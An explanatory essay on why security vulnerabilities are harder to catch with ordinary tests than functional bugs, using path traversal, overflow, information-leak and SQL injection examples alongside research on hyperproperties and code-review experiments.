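# Detecting security vulnerabilities in code compared with detecting functional bugs

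## Bugs, vulnerabilities and how each is detected

A functional bug is an error that makes a program fail to do what its users or specification require, such as a payroll program that leaves out the last day of February. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a system's security policy, the rules about who may read, change or disable what. A payroll program might compute every salary correctly and still let any employee open a colleague's payslip. Developers look for both kinds of flaw mainly by running tests, reviewing one another's changes and using automatic tools to check the code. These methods may not work equally well on both, which matters to a team that releases code once its tests pass.

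### What counts as wrong

Judging a program's behaviour as wrong requires a standard. For functional bugs, the standard is the specification, a statement of what the program must do, which may be a formal document, a two-line request or simply what users expect. Testers turn the specification into a test oracle, which is anything that decides whether the outcome of a run is right or wrong. The oracle is often one line of code that compares an output with an expected value. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes how hard it can be to distinguish correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to inspect the behaviour and decide.

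For vulnerabilities, the standard is the security policy, which is often unwritten. *Vulnerability*, by CERT/CC (a US centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws), defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) use the same wording but add that a condition with no security impact should not count. Impact means more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, or some other breach of policy. Because the policy can be implicit, a program can breach a rule that appears in no document, and tests that developers derive from the written specification will then have no oracle for the breach.

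A threat model fills part of that gap by stating who may attack a system, what they can control and what must be protected. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft by the security group of the web standards body W3C, asks for a diagram of the system's parts and data flows, a discussion of the threats to them, and a response to each threat, even if the response is to accept it. The draft also acknowledges that following a specification is not enough, because web standards leave implementers many choices that affect security even when an implementation conforms fully.

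Research on the subject uses two numbering schemes. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the non-profit MITRE maintains, is a numbered catalogue of types of weakness. A CVE number identifies one known vulnerability in one product, so that vendors, researchers and system administrators can be sure they mean the same flaw. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE entry can describe the root cause of many vulnerabilities with CVE records. For example, *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, the security company Snyk's account of a flaw it disclosed in 2018, lists two archive libraries that had the same type of mistake in separate code: unzipper (CVE-2018-1002203) and mholt/archiver (CVE-2018-1002207).

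### An archive that unpacks outside its folder

Five lines of code are enough to make that mistake. A website lets each user upload an archive, such as a zip file, and unpacks it into that user's own folder. An archive is a list of entries, each with a name and some data. In the tests below, braces enclose a small archive with one entry.

```
function unpack(archive, folder):
    for entry in archive.entries:
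        target = join(folder, entry.name)
        create_parent_folders(target)
        write(target, entry.data)

test ordinary_archive:                          # passes
    unpack({"notes.txt": "hello"}, "/srv/uploads/42")
    assert read("/srv/uploads/42/notes.txt") == "hello"

test entry_stays_in_folder:                     # fails
    unpack({"../../app/new.txt": "x"}, "/srv/uploads/42")
    assert not exists("/srv/app/new.txt")
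```

In a file path, ".." means the parent folder. The name in the second test leads from folder 42 up to "uploads", then up to "srv", and down into "app", which holds the website's code. MITRE's *CWE-22* calls this weakness path traversal. An attacker who can write files at will can replace a program that the server later runs, and the server then runs the attacker's commands.

A developer could test this function for years without finding the problem. The zip format permits such names, but Snyk points out that ordinary archiving tools usually do not let users create them, so an attacker has to craft the file by hand. Every archive a tester makes in the normal way will unpack where it should.

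The repair is to work out where each file would really land before writing it:

```
function unpack(archive, folder):
    root = canonical(folder)
    for entry in archive.entries:
        target = canonical(join(root, entry.name))
        if not starts_with(target, root + "/"):
            return error("entry leaves the folder")
        create_parent_folders(target)
        write(target, entry.data)
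```

The function "canonical" resolves every ".." and every symbolic link (a file that points to another place) and returns the plain path. Both tests now pass. Without the slash after "root", the name "../421/x" would pass the check, because it resolves to "/srv/uploads/421/x", which also begins with "/srv/uploads/42", and the attacker would reach another user's folder. A tidier version would check all the names before writing anything, so that a rejected archive isn't left partly extracted.

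It is easy to write a plausible repair that does not work, and MITRE lists several. One deletes only the first "../" from the name, which turns "../../app/new.txt" into "../app/new.txt". The file then lands in "/srv/uploads/app", which is still outside the user's folder, but the security test passes because it checks only "/srv/app". An attacker can reach "/srv/app" again by adding one more "../". Deleting every "../" in a single pass fails on ".../...//", because the two deletions leave a new "../". Another repair checks that the path begins with the right folder but does so before resolving it, and therefore accepts "/safe_dir/../important.dat". A security test, like any other test, covers only the inputs that someone thought of.

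Whether the original five lines contain a vulnerability depends on the threat model. On the website, the attacker is anyone who can upload. He controls every byte of the archive, including the file names, and the files outside his folder need protection. If the same code is in a script that only the server's administrator can run, on archives she made herself, she gains nothing from a traversal because she can already write anywhere. MITRE describes such a traversal as possibly valid behaviour or, at worst, "a bug instead of a vulnerability".

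### Where the two categories overlap

The archive flaw is an ordinary coding mistake. On a strict reading, it could even be called a functional bug, since the function was supposed to write into the folder and did not. Many vulnerabilities are like this, and official definitions reflect the overlap. One of the definitions in NIST's *weakness*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, is a "bug or fault type" that someone can exploit. NIST's *vulnerability*, another entry, lists more than fifteen definitions. Several require a breach of security policy, but one covers any software error that causes unintended behaviour, which would make nearly every functional bug a vulnerability.

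That wide reading is close to the truth in some software. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system and controls all memory and hardware. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* states that "almost any bug might be exploitable" there, often without anyone noticing when the bug is fixed. The kernel's developers therefore assign a CVE number to any bug fix that they identify as a potential security matter, and they describe themselves as overly cautious in doing so. Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman writes, in a post quoted in LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*, that the project went from issuing no CVE numbers to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025. This happened because the developers began to assign the numbers themselves, not because the kernel suddenly became less secure. Choices of this kind affect any study that counts CVEs.

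Other vulnerabilities involve no coding mistake. SANS, a security training organisation, follows the security author Gary McGraw in separating implementation bugs from design flaws. Implementation bugs are numerous and comparatively easy to find by scanning and review, while design flaws cost more to repair and take training to understand. Code with a design flaw may do exactly what was asked. For example, programmers might faultlessly follow a specification that tells them to protect stored passwords with a particular algorithm, but ten years later faster computers can break that algorithm. The CVE Program allows its members to treat such a change as a new vulnerability, even though the code is the same. Its rules also cover insecure default settings and specifications that nobody can use securely. Every correct implementation of such a specification is vulnerable but would still pass a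 conformity test.

### Generic rules and unstated policies

Some flaws break a rule that holds for almost any program, while others break a rule specific to one program. This distinction explains which flaws get found better than the division between slips and design flaws, which is useful for deciding what to repair.

A generic rule applies to almost any program. The standard example is never to write past the end of a buffer, the stretch of memory that a program sets aside for some data. If a program reserves 64 bytes for a name and copies in whatever arrives, a longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may take control of the program. Recognising this error doesn't require knowing what the program is for, so a toolmaker can write the rule once and apply it to everyone's code.

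An unstated policy is a rule specific to one application that its specification leaves out. For example, a clinic asks its developers to let a logged-in user open a record by its number. The page they build does this, but a patient whose own record is number 1051 can type 1052 into the address bar and read a stranger's diagnosis. It was obvious to everyone at the clinic that patients may see only their own records, which is presumably why nobody wrote the rule down. The same code would be correct in a public library's catalogue, where anyone may look up any book by number, so you can't tell from the code alone whether it is vulnerable.

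At a conference in 2012, Jacob West and Alexander Hoole of HP Fortify, a maker of static analysis tools, presented a grid, which SANS reproduces. It classifies flaws by whether they are generic or application-specific, and by whether they are explicit in the code or only implied by it. Off-the-shelf tools find generic, explicit flaws, which West and Hoole said make up 50 per cent of all security bugs. Generic flaws that are only implied need expert review or penetration testing, in which a specialist plays the attacker. Finding explicit, application-specific flaws requires writing custom rules or reading the code by hand. Application-specific flaws that are only implied "probably can't be found".

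The 50 per cent figure comes from a vendor's slide, and SANS gives no method for it, so it deserves little weight. The layout of the grid is more useful than the number, although its last cell is too pessimistic. SANS classes access control among the requirements that developers find easy to understand, code and test, like any other part of a system. It is hard to notice that a rule such as "patients may open only their own records" is missing, but once somebody at the clinic writes it down, a programmer can test it in a few minutes.

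The rule against path traversal is close to generic. Nearly every program that takes file names from untrusted users must access only files inside the intended folder, but someone still has to establish which folder that is and which users are untrusted.

### Ways of looking

In code review, someone other than the author reads a code change before the project accepts it. Reviewers can use knowledge that isn't in any file, such as what a clinic's patients expect, but they have limited time and attention.

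Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They may match known bad patterns or use taint analysis to follow untrusted data, for example from the name of an uploaded entry to the call that writes a file.

A property is a precise condition that every run of a program must satisfy, such as "every file this function writes lies inside the folder". Property checking checks whether any run breaks that condition, either by running the program on many generated inputs (fuzzing) or by trying to prove that no such run exists.

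MITRE rates source-code review, static analysis of source code, fuzzing and formal methods all "High" for effectiveness at detecting path traversal. It takes most of these ratings from a 2014 survey of detection methods and gives no detection rates, so the ratings show that each method can find the flaw but not how often it does.

Every detection method makes two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm where there is no flaw. A static analysis tool produces one if it does not recognise the check in the repaired function and keeps reporting the function, or if it reports the administrator's private script as a vulnerability. The second case is why MITRE warns that analysers may need tuning for cases that only privileged users can exploit. A false negative is a flaw that raises no alarm, as when a tool's rules omit archive entries from the list of untrusted data. Reducing one kind of error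 tends to increase the other. A tool that reports every file access will miss no path traversal, but people will soon stop reading its reports because so many are false alarms. A detection rate is therefore of little use in judging a tool without the matching false-positive rate.

### Writing, detecting and exploiting

People who argue about whether vulnerabilities are "harder" than bugs often have different events in mind. They may mean a developer avoiding a flaw while writing code, someone detecting it while inspecting the finished code, or an attacker exploiting it in practice. The archive flaw has a separate history for each event.

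The flaw entered so much code because Java had no central library for high-level work with archives, according to Snyk, so programmers wrote their own extraction code and shared vulnerable snippets on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. *Zip Path Traversal*, Google's guidance for Android developers, adds that Java's default zip package does not check entry names, so the code that calls it must. Snyk sells scanners and therefore has a commercial interest in its count of thousands of affected projects, but its public list includes projects from Amazon and Apache, which have competent programmers. The episode shows how easily people write this flaw. They might still find it if someone asked them to look for it, because a reviewer who knows about ".." needs to examine only one line.

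Exploitation depends on whether an attacker can reach the code and what they would gain there. MITRE's observed examples include a cloud virtualisation platform that let anyone upload an archive without logging in and then followed the ".." in its entry names. Attackers exploited this flaw. If the platform had required a login, the extraction code would have been just as wrong but much harder to reach. The Linux kernel documentation similarly notes that many of the kernel's CVEs are irrelevant to any given machine because the machine never runs the affected code. A record of attacks alone therefore cannot show whether an unexploited flaw was easy to detect or simply out of attackers' reach.

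## Why tests that show a program works do not show it is secure

A team that releases code once its tests pass assumes that because the program behaved correctly on the inputs testers tried, it will behave correctly for users. This inference is often reasonable for functional bugs, because testers try the kind of input that users send, but it is much weaker for vulnerabilities. Several arguments support this claim, though some apply just as well to functional bugs.

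### Inputs that users send and inputs that attackers choose

Tests cover only a sample of a program's possible inputs. Engineers who estimate software reliability assume that this sample follows the program's operational profile, which is the pattern of normal use. If it does, a program that passes ten thousand tests will probably fail its users rarely. But many vulnerabilities depend on an adversary deliberately entering abnormal data, which falls outside that profile, as Ozment points out in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Security depends on the worst input that anyone can send, so a low average failure rate on the inputs that users send does not show that a program is secure.

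Suppose a program that opens image files reads a 32-bit number giving the length of a caption, adds one to make room for an end marker, and reserves that much memory. The number can take 4,294,967,296 values. If it is the largest of them, adding one makes it wrap round to zero, like a car's odometer. The program then reserves no memory and copies the caption over whatever lies next to it. Every other value works. The chance that a million tests with random lengths include the bad one is

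1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.023 per cent. Tests that use real captions have practically no chance, because nobody writes a caption of four billion characters. An attacker who reads the code doesn't need to guess. He sees the addition, asks which number would break it, and puts that number in a file.

The example slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because careful testers routinely try the largest value of every field. Random testing can also find the bad value. Three billion random tests give an even chance of hitting it, which takes about three and a half days at 10,000 tests a second. But if the flaw appears only when two such values occur together, the same machine would need about 40 million years for the same chance.

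A functional bug can also occur for only one input value. If a currency converter gives a wrong answer for one amount in four billion, the tests will miss it, but so will nearly every user, so the bug does little harm. A missed vulnerability that only one input triggers can do as much harm as one that every input triggers, because the attacker will send exactly that input.

Attackers can also choose the order of their actions. If a website offers twenty actions, there are 64 million sequences of six, and testers will mostly try the ones that make sense to a customer. Some attackers control the program's environment as well. *Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002) describes Internet Explorer's Content Advisor, which by default blocked every website without a content rating. But if the browser failed to load one library file, the user could visit any site. A tester could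 have tried a thousand addresses and seen the filter work every time. The paper explains that conditions such as disk errors and memory failures are difficult to produce in a test lab, so testers only superficially explore the code that handles them.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Even a test that runs the harmful input will pass if it checks only the expected output. Thompson (2003) argues in *Why security testing is hard* that testing fairly easily detects when a program fails to do what its designers intended, but not what else it may do in the process.

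Thompson and Whittaker draw two overlapping circles, one for what the software should do and one for what it does. Testers learn to look for missing or incorrect behaviour, which falls in the part of the first circle outside the overlap. Many vulnerabilities lie in the part of the second circle outside the overlap, which contains behaviour that nobody specified. Their example is a media player that plays every file correctly but writes an unencrypted copy to temporary storage, where a pirate can collect it. A test that checks the picture and sound will pass, and the correct playback makes the side effect harder to notice.

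They recommend monitoring what a program does to files, system settings and the network while the ordinary tests run. In Thompson's *Take It From Me*, a column about a security tester's day, the tester starts with the low-severity functional bug reports that most colleagues pass over. The worst security bugs often have subtle symptoms, such as an unexpected temporary file or a few extra network packets.

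Thompson and Whittaker searched bug databases, incident reports and advisories for their catalogue of attacks, but they do not report how many vulnerabilities consist of extra behaviour. The count would depend partly on wording, since the clinic page that displays a stranger's record can accurately be described as doing something extra or as lacking a check. Testing for extra behaviour is also difficult in practice because every program does many things its specification leaves out, such as reserving memory, keeping logs and storing copies of data it may need again. A monitor can reveal the media player's temporary file, but someone still has to decide whether the file matters. It is harmless if the video is a family recording but serious if it is a film that a studio sells with copy protection. A test that a program does "nothing else" therefore needs a policy about which other things are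 forbidden.

### Finding one flaw and finding all of them

Outside researchers regularly find vulnerabilities in commercial software, usually without the design documents or source code. A 2003 article in ;login:, a magazine for system administrators and programmers, asked why the vendors' own testers, who have both, had not found these vulnerabilities first.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined a contest to find bugs in a large product such as Windows 2000. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian works for the British Army and has to learn of the bugs before Paddy does. Anderson supposed that the product has a million bugs and that each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find.

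If every hour of testing has the same small chance of exposing a particular bug, and the bug takes M hours to find on average, then T hours of testing will find it with probability 1 − exp(−T/M), which is about T/M when T is much smaller than M. In this example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. Paddy, an attacker, can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so his chance of finding any particular bug is one in a million, and he can expect to find one bug. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year, so his chance of finding any particular bug is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1 per cent. He can expect to find about 10,000 bugs, but there is only about a 1 per cent chance that Paddy's is among them.

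Those are not the numbers Anderson printed.

| Brian's results | Anderson's figures | What the stated inputs give |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in a year | 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Chance of having found Paddy's bug after a year | 10% | about 1% |
| Chance after ten years | treated as certain | about 10% |

The printed figures for one year would fit a budget of 100 million hours, so Anderson probably dropped or added a zero. Even with that budget, Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug after ten years would be 63 per cent, not a certainty. The slip does not weaken the argument, because the correct arithmetic makes Brian's yearly chance a tenth of what Anderson thought.

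If a particular bug takes an average of M hours of testing to find, an attacker can expect to find one bug in M hours divided by the number of bugs. A defender needs about M hours for a reasonable chance of having found that same bug. The defender therefore needs more testing time than the attacker by a factor of about the number of bugs, which is a million here.

However, Paddy and Brian find bugs at the same hourly rate, and in the model a vulnerability is no harder to find than any other bug with the same M. The difference lies in their goals. If a quality manager fixes 10,000 of a million equally troublesome functional bugs, users meet 1 per cent fewer failures, which is slow but real progress. If Brian fixes 10,000, the number of bugs Paddy can expect to find in the next year falls from 1 to 0.99. The model supports the claim that large programs are hard to make secure, but not the claim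 that individual vulnerabilities are hard to detect.

Anderson considered three ways out of the trap:

- Perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs about 100,000 hours, which he could get from a hundred volunteers or by trading information. That is still a hundredth of Brian's budget.
- One repair may remove many flaws together. If half of the security-critical bugs are stack overflows, a kind of buffer error, a new compiler might eliminate them all.
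- The security-critical part of the system could be small enough to search thoroughly. If Brian can concentrate on a thousandth of the code, and each flaw there takes a million hours in place of a billion, his ten million hours will find practically all of them. Anderson doubted that vendors would build such systems soon, because they make applications harder to write and vendors compete for application developers.

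### Do searchers really find different bugs?

The 1 per cent figure depends on Paddy and Brian searching at random and independently. If both tend to look in the same places, Brian has a better chance of finding Paddy's bug.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla made a similar assumption for a different purpose. He reasoned that researchers probe different sections of a program, so their finds should be mostly independent, and any remaining vulnerability is equally likely to be found next. If the program has many vulnerabilities, two people will seldom find the same one. When a mailing list reader objected that experience suggested the opposite, Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

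Ozment studied Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited anyone, 14 (7.7 per cent) had at least two independent reporters. He could count only second reports that arrived while Microsoft was preparing a patch, which usually took less than three months, so the true rate was probably higher. However, Microsoft may have merged reports of slightly different flaws, which would make the measured rate too high. A later press release from the research organisation RAND, quoted by the security company Flashpoint, gives a lower estimate, a chance of about 5.7 per cent a year that two people find the same zero-day vulnerability (one still unknown to the public). The two rates cover different sets of flaws and different periods, so they don't measure quite the same thing. The Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) still described research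 on rediscovery as immature.

Researchers can be expected to find some of the same flaws. Ozment notes that they use similar tools, and that when someone publicises a new class of flaw, others look for more examples of it. He concludes that discovery is basically random, with some predictable influences. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, he also identifies the assumption that discoveries are independent as a particular shortcoming of existing models.

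A related question is whether defenders ever find all of a program's vulnerabilities. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in the programs he studied, which would mean that years of repairs had made little difference. Ozment fitted two models to 39 vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD, and both suggested that the number remaining was shrinking. In a note added to his paper, he reports that a larger study with Stuart Schechter in 2006 also found a decline, though it was later and slower. Anderson's model therefore probably exaggerates the defender's disadvantage, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if the rediscovery rate were several times higher than in Anderson's model, Brian would still not find Paddy's bug in most years.

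### A leak that no single run can reveal

Each flaw described so far can be seen by watching the right run closely enough, but some security policies cannot be checked that way. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops the theory of such policies.

A trace is the sequence of states a program passes through in one run, and a system is modeled as the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, so each run passes or fails regardless of the others. The system satisfies P if all its traces are acceptable, or T ⊆ P.

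A safety property is a trace property that forbids some "bad thing". The bad thing must occur within a finite part of the run, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Much of security requires only safety properties. One example is a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Access control is another, since one operation without the necessary rights is a breach. The clinic's rule that patients may open only their own records is therefore a safety property, and a single run that displays another patient's record proves a violation. The rule against writing past the end of a buffer is also a safety property.

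A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, containing the trace set of every system that a policy allows. A system with trace set T satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, so whether a system satisfies the policy depends on all of its runs together. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret information has no effect on what the public can observe.

Suppose the clinic's website has a page for people who have forgotten their password:

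```
function forgot_password(address):
    if address in patients:              # the patient list is secret
        email_link(address)
        return "We have sent you a link."
    return "We do not know this address."
```

A stranger types in Ana's address. The table shows two possible runs, which differ only in whether Ana is a patient.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Address typed in (public) | ana@example.org | ana@example.org |
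| Ana is a patient (secret) | yes | no |
| Reply on the screen (public) | "We have sent you a link." | "We do not know this address." |

Both replies are true and helpful, and a functional test would probably require them. But the stranger typed the same thing in both runs and saw different replies, so the reply reveals whether Ana is a patient at the clinic.

Neither run alone proves that the page leaks information. A page that always displayed the same reply would leak nothing through its wording, yet it could produce run 1 exactly if it always gave the first reply, or run 2 if it always gave the second. Any test that checks one run at a time and accepts everything these two safe pages do must therefore also accept the leaking page. A tester who compares the two runs will see the leak.

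The usual repair is to show everyone the same sentence, such as "If we know this address, we have sent a link." The wording then satisfies noninterference. But the page may still take longer to reply when it sends an email, so a stranger who times the replies could learn whether the site knows the address. Whether the repaired page leaks depends on what a stranger can observe under the threat model.

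Two finite runs of a program are enough to prove this kind of leak, whereas one is enough to prove a violation of an ordinary safety property. Clarkson and Schneider therefore class policies against such leaks as 2-safety, and they show that a tool can check one by checking an ordinary safety property of two copies of the program running side by side. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues note in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* that the standard logics for stating requirements can refer to only one run at a time. These logics therefore need an extension to express noninterference.

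Filling in details that a design leaves open can also break a hyperproperty, such as a confidentiality policy, even though it cannot break a functional requirement on individual runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that they must not depend on it. A programmer then writes a version that always outputs the secret bit. The original system could already produce every run of this version, so the new version satisfies every trace property that the original did. But it violates the confidentiality policy because its output always reveals the secret.

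The division between trace properties and hyperproperties does not match the division between functional bugs and vulnerabilities. Access control is a security requirement, yet it is a trace property. The performance requirement that the average response time over all runs stay under a second is a hyperproperty. The argument explains why information leaks are harder to detect with ordinary tests, but it does not apply to the clinic's record page or to buffer overflows.

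### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, to argue that no tool can find every vulnerability. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, not of how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine correctly and in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it.

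The argument for memory errors is slightly different because they concern what happens during a run as well as the final result. If a programmer adds a write past the end of a buffer after the last line of any program that has no memory errors, the new program makes a memory error only if the original finishes. A perfect detector of memory errors could therefore decide whether any such program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide this.

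Neither result separates security from correctness. Whether a program returns a sorted list for every input is just as undecidable as whether it never reveals the password. If anything, some functional requirements are harder to test. A safety violation shows up in a finite run, so a tester who tries every input for long enough will eventually find it. But if the requirement is that a program always eventually replies, no finite run can prove that it won't.

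Rice's theorem rules out only a tool that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is secure, and programmers can write code in a style that makes such proofs easier. A tool can return "don't know" for difficult programs. It can also report every program that it cannot prove safe, which eliminates false negatives for that property but produces false positives.

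### Complete correctness and free oracles

Strictly speaking, functional correctness also covers every input. A sorting function is correct only if it sorts every possible list, and a thousand successful tests cannot prove that it does, just as they cannot prove that it never overwrites memory. A complete specification would also settle many security questions. If the clinic had specified one fixed reply for its password page, the leaking version would have been a functional bug, and an ordinary test of a single run could have caught it. On this view, vulnerabilities are functional bugs that turn up under unusual inputs, and the arguments about sampling show only that tests cannot rule out flaws of any kind.

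This objection is mostly right as a matter of logic, but security and functionality differ in how much correctness people need and how much of it they write down. Customers can be content with a spreadsheet program that has a thousand rare bugs, because each customer meets few of them, but an attacker needs only one of those bugs to be exploitable. The clinic is also unlikely to specify exactly what every page must not reveal, so its developers would have no complete specification to prove the program correct against. And a proof covers only the behaviour that its authors chose to model, so a proof about the wording of a reply would not cover the time the reply takes.

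Some vulnerabilities are easier to test for than functional bugs. To find functional bugs in a program that calculates income tax, a tester must know the correct tax for each set of earnings, which may require an accountant. The rule against writing past the end of a buffer is generic, so it can serve as a test oracle (a way to tell whether a test has failed) without anyone working out the correct answers. A machine can then run the program on millions of generated inputs and stop when the rule is broken. Sanitizers make violations hard to miss by stopping the program at the moment it breaks such a rule.

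A free oracle does not help a tester reach the flaw. The image program will still run correctly until it receives the one bad length. Not every memory error is a vulnerability, either. Functional testing also has some free oracles, since almost no program should crash or freeze.

The flaw in the clinic's record page, by contrast, is easy to reach but hard to recognize. An automated tool that tries every record number will detect only that the pages load normally, because nobody has given it the clinic's rule.

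## Experiments with developers and security experts

People who read code can notice flaws that no automatic rule describes. To measure how often they do, experimenters give developers code with a known flaw and count how many report it. That number depends heavily on the flaw and on what the experimenters tell developers to look for.

### A bug and a vulnerability in one code change

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, put a functional bug and a vulnerability in the same code change and asked 146 people to review it online. The change was about 140 lines of Java that let a company manage its employees' holidays. It wasn't part of an existing project, so no participant already knew the code. Most participants worked in software, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. At first, the researchers told them only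 that the study was about improving code review.

Everyone's version had the same functional bug, a corner case, which is an error that appears only for inputs at the edge of what the program handles. The vulnerability came in two versions. For 80 people it was an SQL injection, in a line that builds a database query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
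```

If someone submits `' OR '1'='1` as an employee number, the quotation marks end the number early and the rest becomes part of the query, making its condition true for every employee in the table. The other 66 people received code that accepted a quantity without checking that it was positive, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. For example, a program that subtracts the days an employee requests from her remaining allowance will add five days if she requests minus five.

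Both vulnerabilities come from a failure to check input, and a reviewer could recognise either one from the changed lines alone. But SQL injection is a standard textbook example, while no well-known attack would remind a reviewer to check for a negative quantity.

| | SQL injection version (80 people) | Negative quantity version (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the functional bug | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |
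| Found the vulnerability in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found the vulnerability only after a warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found the vulnerability | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. Some percentages printed in the paper do not match those counts, such as the 18 per cent it gives for 14 people out of 66. The paper also describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52). The probability of reviewers finding it was about three times as high.

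Of the 146 participants, 76 (52 per cent) found the functional bug, which was harder to find than the SQL injection and easier to find than the negative quantity vulnerability. Of the 66 people whose version contained the negative quantity vulnerability, 37 found the functional bug and only 14 found the vulnerability, in the same file and on the same reading. This is good evidence that people who are reading competently still miss some vulnerabilities. The SQL injection result is equally good evidence that this is not true of vulnerabilities in general.

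The comparison can't support much more than that, because the researchers included the functional bug only to check that participants were paying attention. If most of the people who missed the vulnerability had also missed the bug, they would probably have been careless. The researchers therefore chose a kind of bug that reviewers usually check for, and didn't try to make it as hard to find as the vulnerabilities. With a subtler bug, the figure might have been 10 per cent instead of 52.

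The check found no significant association between finding the functional bug and finding the vulnerability. Participants who missed the vulnerability were therefore not simply those who made no effort, and skill at spotting the bug did not clearly help them find the vulnerability.

The negative quantity could also be considered a corner case, since it is at the edge of the expected range and a strict specification of a holiday system would reject it. A reviewer who asks whether the code handles unusual requests will think of an employee taking her last remaining day, or a holiday that runs past New Year, but to think of minus five days he has to ask what a dishonest employee would type. Eight of the people who never found this vulnerability said they had mistaken the functional bug for it.

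After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second reading, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative quantity did. Nobody reported the functional bug on the second reading.

Some of the improvement may have come from rereading the code, since no group reread it without a warning. Participants also learned from the warning that a flaw existed, which reviewers at work seldom know.

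### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems by randomly assigning 150 people to four groups with different instructions and having each person review the code once. The code was a 160-line Java feature for registering website users. The researchers told everyone to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests, which put them in the position of a team about to release tested code.

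The code had two vulnerabilities. When a database operation failed, the program copied the whole query into an error log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, where anyone with access could read them. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function. Hash functions turn a password into a string that should be impractical to turn back, so that a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords. But MD5 is fast by design, which lets an attacker try guesses very quickly, and researchers have known for years how to break it in other ways.

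One group received no instructions about security. The researchers told a second group of their interest in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. A third group received the same instruction and a checklist of 22 questions, shortened from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The last group received the same instruction and a list of seven questions, all relevant to this change.

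| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the broken hash function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 tailored questions (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The last figure is 61 per cent in the paper, but 28 out of 41 is 68.

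Reviewers given a sentence or two of instruction detected far more vulnerabilities, although the instruction did not reveal that the code had any. The paper's claim that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability is also based on a ratio of odds. Counting both flaws together, the three instructed groups made 54 per cent of the possible detections and the uninstructed group made 12 per cent, so instruction made detection about four and a half times as likely. Nobody in the uninstructed group found both flaws.

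The checklists added no significant benefit, even though the tailored one nearly gave away the answers. Some participants found a list useful. One had overlooked the data going into the log until he read a question about it and went back to check. But a question about whether an algorithm is strong enough can't help a reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong. One such participant wrote, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice".

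With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The tailored checklist raised detection of the broken hash function by 7 percentage points over the instruction alone, and a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 28. That interval is too wide to conclude that checklists are useless, but the result suggests that a team should try the instruction first, since it takes almost no effort. The experiment covered only a single session, so it did not test whether the instruction would still work after many reviews, when reviewers may have stopped reading it.

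Even with the instruction, about half of the reviewers missed the password leak. Reviewers also missed vulnerabilities in an earlier experiment on reviews devoted entirely to security. Researchers hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and no developer found all seven. The vulnerabilities were SQL injections, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (which makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended).

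The reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between good and poor reviewers may be that the good ones are more willing to report anything doubtful. The two experiments by Braz's team measured how many people found the planted flaws but not how many harmless lines they reported, so some of the gain from telling people to look for security flaws could have come with more false alarms.

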